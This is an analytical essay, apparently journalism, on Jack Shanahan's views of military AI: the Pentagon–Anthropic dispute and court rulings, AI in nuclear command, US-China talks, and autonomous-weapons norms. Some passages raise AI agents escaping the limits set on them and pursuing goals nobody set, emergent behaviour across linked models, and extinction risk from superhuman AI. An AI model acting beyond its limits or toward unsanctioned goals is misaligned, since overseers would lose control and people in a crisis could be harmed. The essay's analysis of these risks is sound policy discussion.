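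Google has changed its position. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI all accepted the Pentagon's terms. But hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter backing Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over surveillance and "lethal autonomy without human authorization", according to Ma (2026).

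### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument was about who makes its operational decisions. Parnell wrote that it would not "let ANY company dictate the terms" of them. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that elected and appointed leaders must control technology deep inside the military, and that the Pentagon can't trust a system that a private company can switch off. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and commanders need to know before a battle what their software will do.

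Michael made a practical case for autonomous weapons on the *All-In* podcast in March. He described a scenario in which a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond. A human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, he said, and an autonomous interception in space would carry little risk. He also asked who could oppose a laser that shot down drones by itself to protect sleeping soldiers.

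According to Michael, Anthropic offered an exception for each case he raised, and the talks went on like this for three months. He decided that exceptions would not work, because he could not predict every military use of AI for the next 20 years. His argument is good, because a flat ban on autonomous weapons would cover a laser that picks out and destroys drones without further human action, which few people object to. Shanahan's post does not address such cases.

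However, the missile scenario is a weak argument for putting an LLM in the weapon. *Anthropic and the DoW* points out that a large and fairly slow model is poorly suited to guiding an interceptor, which needs fast, specialized software. Claude might help write that software in advance. Shanahan objected to LLMs in fully autonomous weapons, and an air defense system can act on its own without an LLM.

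The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagree about what Anthropic had refused. A defense official said that when Michael asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile, Amodei told him to call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to let Claude be used for missile defense, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

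OpenAI announced its own deal on the night of the deadline. Chief executive Sam Altman said the deal barred domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. Lewin said the same deal allowed all lawful uses, and that Anthropic had rejected such a compromise. Both descriptions can be accurate if the protections only follow current law and policy, but then a change in either could weaken them. Anthropic had complained that the compromise language it saw would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

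Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible" but said it should act on it by canceling the contract. This is the best answer to both sides because it leaves the government and the supplier free to refuse each other's terms. Shanahan would still have regretted losing Claude, but he most harshly criticized the punishment of Anthropic.

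### The court cases

Two courts have reached different results, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on August 27, 2026. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Her order blocked the designation, the instruction to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

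Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty about a supplier that reserved control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more receptive to that concern in the second case, and on September 25 it upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News (2026), in *Federal appeals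 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The judges in the majority had used AI's unreliability as an argument for the government. At the hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Shanahan had concluded from much the same premise that Anthropic was right to limit what Claude did. Unpredictability is a poor reason to single out Anthropic, because its rivals' models are unpredictable too, whereas distrust of the vendor is at least specific to the company.

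The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. In February, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude, but it was still doing so in late September, which fits Shanahan's warning about how deeply the model was embedded. His prediction that everyone would lose looks less certain, since Anthropic's main rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

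## Nuclear weapons, competition with China and extinction risk

Shanahan told his Georgetown audience in September 2019 that they would find "no stronger proponent" of AI across the Pentagon, but he made an exception for nuclear command and control. This term covers the authority, procedures and systems a leader uses to learn of an attack and order a nuclear strike. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon was beginning to modernize these systems, many of which dated from the Cold War, but that the JAIC was not involved.

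He gave two reasons for the exception, that using nuclear weapons was "the ultimate human decision" and that AI was immature and needed a lot of testing. Only the second reason could stop applying as the technology improves. He did not say in 2019 which mattered more to him.

### The "dead hand" proposal

Shanahan had read an article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, that said the United States needed a "dead hand", and his immediate answer was "No. We do not." The name refers to Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union deployed in the late 1980s to launch its remaining missiles if its leaders feared losing the ability to command them.

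In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the president had less and less time to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could also knock out parts of the command system before being detected.

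Their solution was for the president to choose responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and order the strike. This goes further than Perimeter, as they acknowledged, because the system would act on its own assessment of the threat.

They were less certain than their title suggested. They called AI "no panacea" and noted that it could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way it had learned the board game Go. They also described three alternatives for the United States. It could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, to put them under the same time pressure and give them a reason to negotiate.

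Building forces that can survive an attack is a better answer than automation, because a president who knows that enough weapons will survive does not have to respond within six minutes. Survivable forces aren't a complete answer, since an attack could still kill the president or cut communications. But an automated response to a false alarm would start the war the system was meant to prevent.

Paul Scharre of CNAS gave the best-known example of a false alarm in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), an event on AI in nuclear command. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of five incoming American missiles. He thought a real surprise attack would involve far more than five, and he knew the warning satellites were new, so he reported a malfunction. A machine with a preapproved response to five missiles would have carried it out. O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin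 in the same magazine with *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

### Why a human decision is not enough

By 2025 Shanahan thought that keeping AI away from the launch decision was only a start. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for the magazine Arms Control Today, Shanahan (2025) welcomed this nonbinding agreement but warned that it overshadowed the harder problem that AI might give leaders false confidence in the information they were using to decide.

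The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and a "staggering" number of conventional sensors and networks feed or could feed into them. Leaders might have days to weigh the information from these systems, or only minutes if they plan to launch before enemy missiles land. Shanahan described four ways AI could mislead leaders.

**Cascading errors and emergent behavior.** A model that is flawed or that an enemy has manipulated can pass its error to other systems, and a small mistake can have large effects when many models are connected. Models that work together may also behave in ways nobody programmed or expected. Shanahan had no evidence that the military had fielded a true self-learning system, but he thought such behavior might be only a matter of time.

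Shanahan has said that even if the military watches AI closely inside the nuclear systems, it may use AI in drones, intelligence networks and conventional weapons whose reports also reach nuclear decision-makers. Those leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. His examples included Project Maven's computer vision, which he had introduced himself.

**LLMs in analysis.** He thought LLMs posed "a more immediate and underestimated risk" because government agencies were already trying them out. An analyst might use one for a routine assessment that later informs nuclear planning. He considered even the best models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. They also have very little real data to train on, since only two nuclear weapons have ever been used in war.

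**AI agents.** Agents are programs that can take a series of actions toward a goal without a person directing each one. Shanahan expected militaries to adopt them and thought that enforcing limits on what they do would be much harder than giving them tasks. He also worried that LLMs and agents might work together toward goals people had not set.

An invented example shows how these problems could combine. Two nuclear-armed countries are in a crisis, and one moves some fuel trucks between bases. The other country's object-detection software, which that country bought for conventional intelligence, mistakes the trucks for mobile missile launchers. An AI agent that manages the sensors sends another drone to look, and the same software misidentifies the trucks again. An analyst asks an LLM to summarize the night's reports. The summary omits the software's confidence levels and includes the claim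 that two sources show launchers leaving their bases. The president's advisers recommend putting bombers on alert, and the president agrees. The first country sees the bombers and sends out its real launchers.

AI had no authority over nuclear weapons in this example, and the president approved the alert. The mistake was to treat two reports as independent. If the software confuses such trucks with launchers one time in five, two independent reports would both be wrong only one time in 25. But the same software looking at the same trucks will probably repeat its error, so the real chance is still close to one in five.

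Automation bias makes people less likely to catch the mistake, especially in a crisis. At the CSIS debate, Scharre recalled that in 2003 the US Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft while human operators were nominally in control. Although Petrov was right to doubt his screen, Shanahan was as wary of people trusting their instincts over a machine's correct warning as he was of automation bias.

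Shanahan wanted leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) used in assessments that support nuclear options. This is sensible and easy to do. In the example, it would have prompted someone to read the original reports behind the summary, but it would not have exposed the faulty object detector, which isn't generative AI. If analysts come to use LLMs for nearly everything, disclosing only that AI was used will be of little help. A record of which reports depend on the same model would be more useful.

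He also wanted experts to map AI's influence before a crisis, because there may be no time to ask about it during one. He thought wargames would help, but warned that no simulation could capture the whole system.

### What AI could add to nuclear safety

Shanahan was open to some nuclear uses of AI. He acknowledged that it might improve early warning, help verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer. But on balance he thought the dangers of much faster decisions or less human involvement were likely to outweigh the benefits. He was especially worried about AI that could find missile submarines and mobile launchers. A country that expected to lose these weapons in a first strike would have more reason to use them early and to want a dead hand.

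Sarah Mineiro, a space and defense specialist who opposed Scharre at CSIS, argued for going much further. She would allow AI almost everywhere in nuclear command except to release weapons without human supervision. A president has roughly 25 to 30 minutes to respond to a long-range missile, she said, and AI that quickly identifies the missile and its path leaves more of that time for thinking.

The best argument for AI in early warning is that it could give the people in charge extra minutes, but the argument holds only if they use those minutes to think. Shanahan had once expected AI to give conventional targeting staff more time too, but by June 2026 he was no longer sure it would.

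Mineiro also said that AI was already in use throughout nuclear command, including in missile warning. Eight months later Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision procedures. The two statements probably differ partly because Mineiro used a broad legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals set by people. But Shanahan counts the Navy's decades-old Aegis software as AI, so her claim is hard to dismiss under his own usage.

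In his article, Shanahan also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as an example of a leader affirming human control. Cotton did say that AI would remain subordinate to humans, but in the same statement he said his command would use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making". That is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim that nobody intended to do this.

### Competition with China

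In December 2019, Shanahan told the Naval War College that China was "sprinting" to put AI into every part of its military, with willing help from Chinese companies. He said China's military considered the change as important as the arrival of the internal combustion engine and saw a chance to leapfrog American advantages. According to Steele, he repeated his warning from the previous month about losing to an enemy with better machines, this time imagining a China with a fully AI-enabled force in 15 years.

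But in an interview after the talk, he said AI was a strategic competition, not an arms race. He compared AI to electricity, a technology with many uses, and said the United States should adopt it faster whatever China did.

The comparison is fair for maintenance and logistics, where better software is useful even without a rival. It is less convincing for combat, and his own best example of why the United States had to act was a hypothetical war against a better-equipped China. Countries that arm themselves because they fear falling behind each other are in something very like an arms race, even if much of what they buy is software.

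Shanahan returned to the subject in May 2025, when he discussed how to avoid an AI race on the podcast *The Trajectory*. In July he challenged the "arms race" narrative on his podcast with Frazier. His clearest written explanation is in a note to his *Arms Control Today* article. The strategist Colin Gray had argued that competition can be stabilizing if rivals keep a tolerable balance of power. Shanahan replied that this might apply to the naval competitions of the late 19th century, when countries understood the ships they were building. He argued that nobody yet knew how well military AI would perform and that leaders in both China and the United States were exaggerating it, so unrestrained competition was unlikely to bring stability soon.

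This is a better argument than the comparison with electricity. It accepts that the two countries are rivals and explains that a race would be dangerous because each side could overestimate the other and field unreliable systems to keep up. His 2019 warnings, which depicted a Chinese force that had fully mastered AI, could have encouraged this behavior.

Scharre also rejects the term "arms race" in favor of "adoption competition" and notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez. At that level, the Pentagon is not spending on AI as it would in a classic arms race, but the figure excludes the far larger sums that private companies spend on technology the military can use.

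The Trump administration has no such reservations. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

### Track 2 talks

Shanahan has spent several years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. He joined around 2020, just after he retired, when the two sides were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), he said they were "talking past each other". The two sides defined an autonomous weapon differently, and even simple words caused trouble because the Americans would say "system" where the Chinese said "platform". They understood the differences only after both sides had written them down.

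They then discussed how to test military AI. A former senior US official who took part described one exercise in which a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" to hit the other country's plane and kill the pilot. The participants realized that neither government would believe the other that it was an accident. Since neither would let the other's investigators in, the official hoped the two sides could agree on how a country should investigate such an incident itself and fix the weapon before using it again.

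The talks could be tense. The same official recalled a Chinese participant suggesting a 75% safety level. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, the participant asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" He may have been joking.

The official thought that without such talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Former officials could brief their old colleagues "over a beer", and the Americans met Pentagon staff before the May 2024 session in Thailand. The official's account is plausible, but it comes from a participant with a reason to think the work mattered. There is also no sign that either military has adopted the code of conduct or the testing standards.

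Critics suspect that China uses the talks to gather intelligence. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was doing so, but did not mind because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. Shanahan said he understood the cynicism but went in with his "eyes wide open". He said AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons was too serious a matter not to try.

He was still discussing the talks in March 2026, in an interview with DefenseScoop. They may matter more now than when he joined, because the White House's 2025 AI plan did not address further official talks with China, as he pointed out in Arms Control Today.

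### Norms or a treaty

At Georgetown, Shanahan said he disliked and did not use the term "arms control" for AI, because AI was "largely a commercial technology". He was more interested, "at least as a starting point", in international rules and norms of behavior, which do not bind the United States as a treaty would.

He was right that it is hard for countries to control AI as they have controlled missiles. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't easily tell what software a drone carries, and a hospital and an army may use the same AI model. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also finds traditional arms control poorly suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

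But a treaty could ban certain weapons or ways of using them without controlling the technology itself. Chemistry is largely a commercial field too, and most countries have still banned chemical weapons.

Campaigners want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons largely because, in the words of Stanciuc's (2026) title, *"You cannot hold a machine accountable"*. If a weapon chooses the wrong target, its commander can say he did not select the target, and its maker can say the weapon worked as designed. Shanahan accepts part of this argument, since he lists accountability among the challenges inherent in all AI.

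Norms are also easy to weaken. Shanahan notes that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have covered the danger he was writing about, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with a pledge to continue discussions aimed at developing rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. The agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding, so headlines about the result differed widely, from The New Indian Express'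 *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). One diplomat who favored new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

Shanahan's view has changed, at least on nuclear weapons. In 2025 he warned that without agreements or norms, countries would become more likely to put AI into nuclear command. He thought a formal ban on AI launching nuclear weapons was unlikely soon, but wanted governments to build on the Biden-Xi agreement, including in "arms control dialogues." He doesn't appear to have endorsed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Geneva result provides for more talks and leaves the legal force of any rules undecided, which is close to the starting point he preferred in 2019.

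### Extinction risk

In 2019 Shanahan dismissed most talk of AI catastrophe as uninformed hype, sometimes driven by Hollywood, and said he did not see the *Terminator* scenario coming any time soon. He was more open to the possibility of catastrophe by the time he commented on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development.

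Shanahan remained skeptical that AI's current course would lead to human extinction, but acknowledged this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". He favored prudent steps against the worst outcomes and said the book's proposals for global guardrails "deserve serious consideration". A reader quoted these remarks below Marcus's reprint of Shanahan's LinkedIn post on Anthropic.

The comment is worded and signed like a book endorsement, so some praise is to be expected. Shanahan's stated disagreement with the book's main claim is more notable. He didn't say which guardrails he had in mind, and taking a proposal seriously is much weaker than supporting a halt. A halt would also be hard to reconcile with his long campaign for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

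Shanahan can support precautions without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. In the catastrophe he has described in most detail, leaders trust bad information during a nuclear crisis, which could happen without superhuman AI. He wrote in Arms Control Today that there might be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations.
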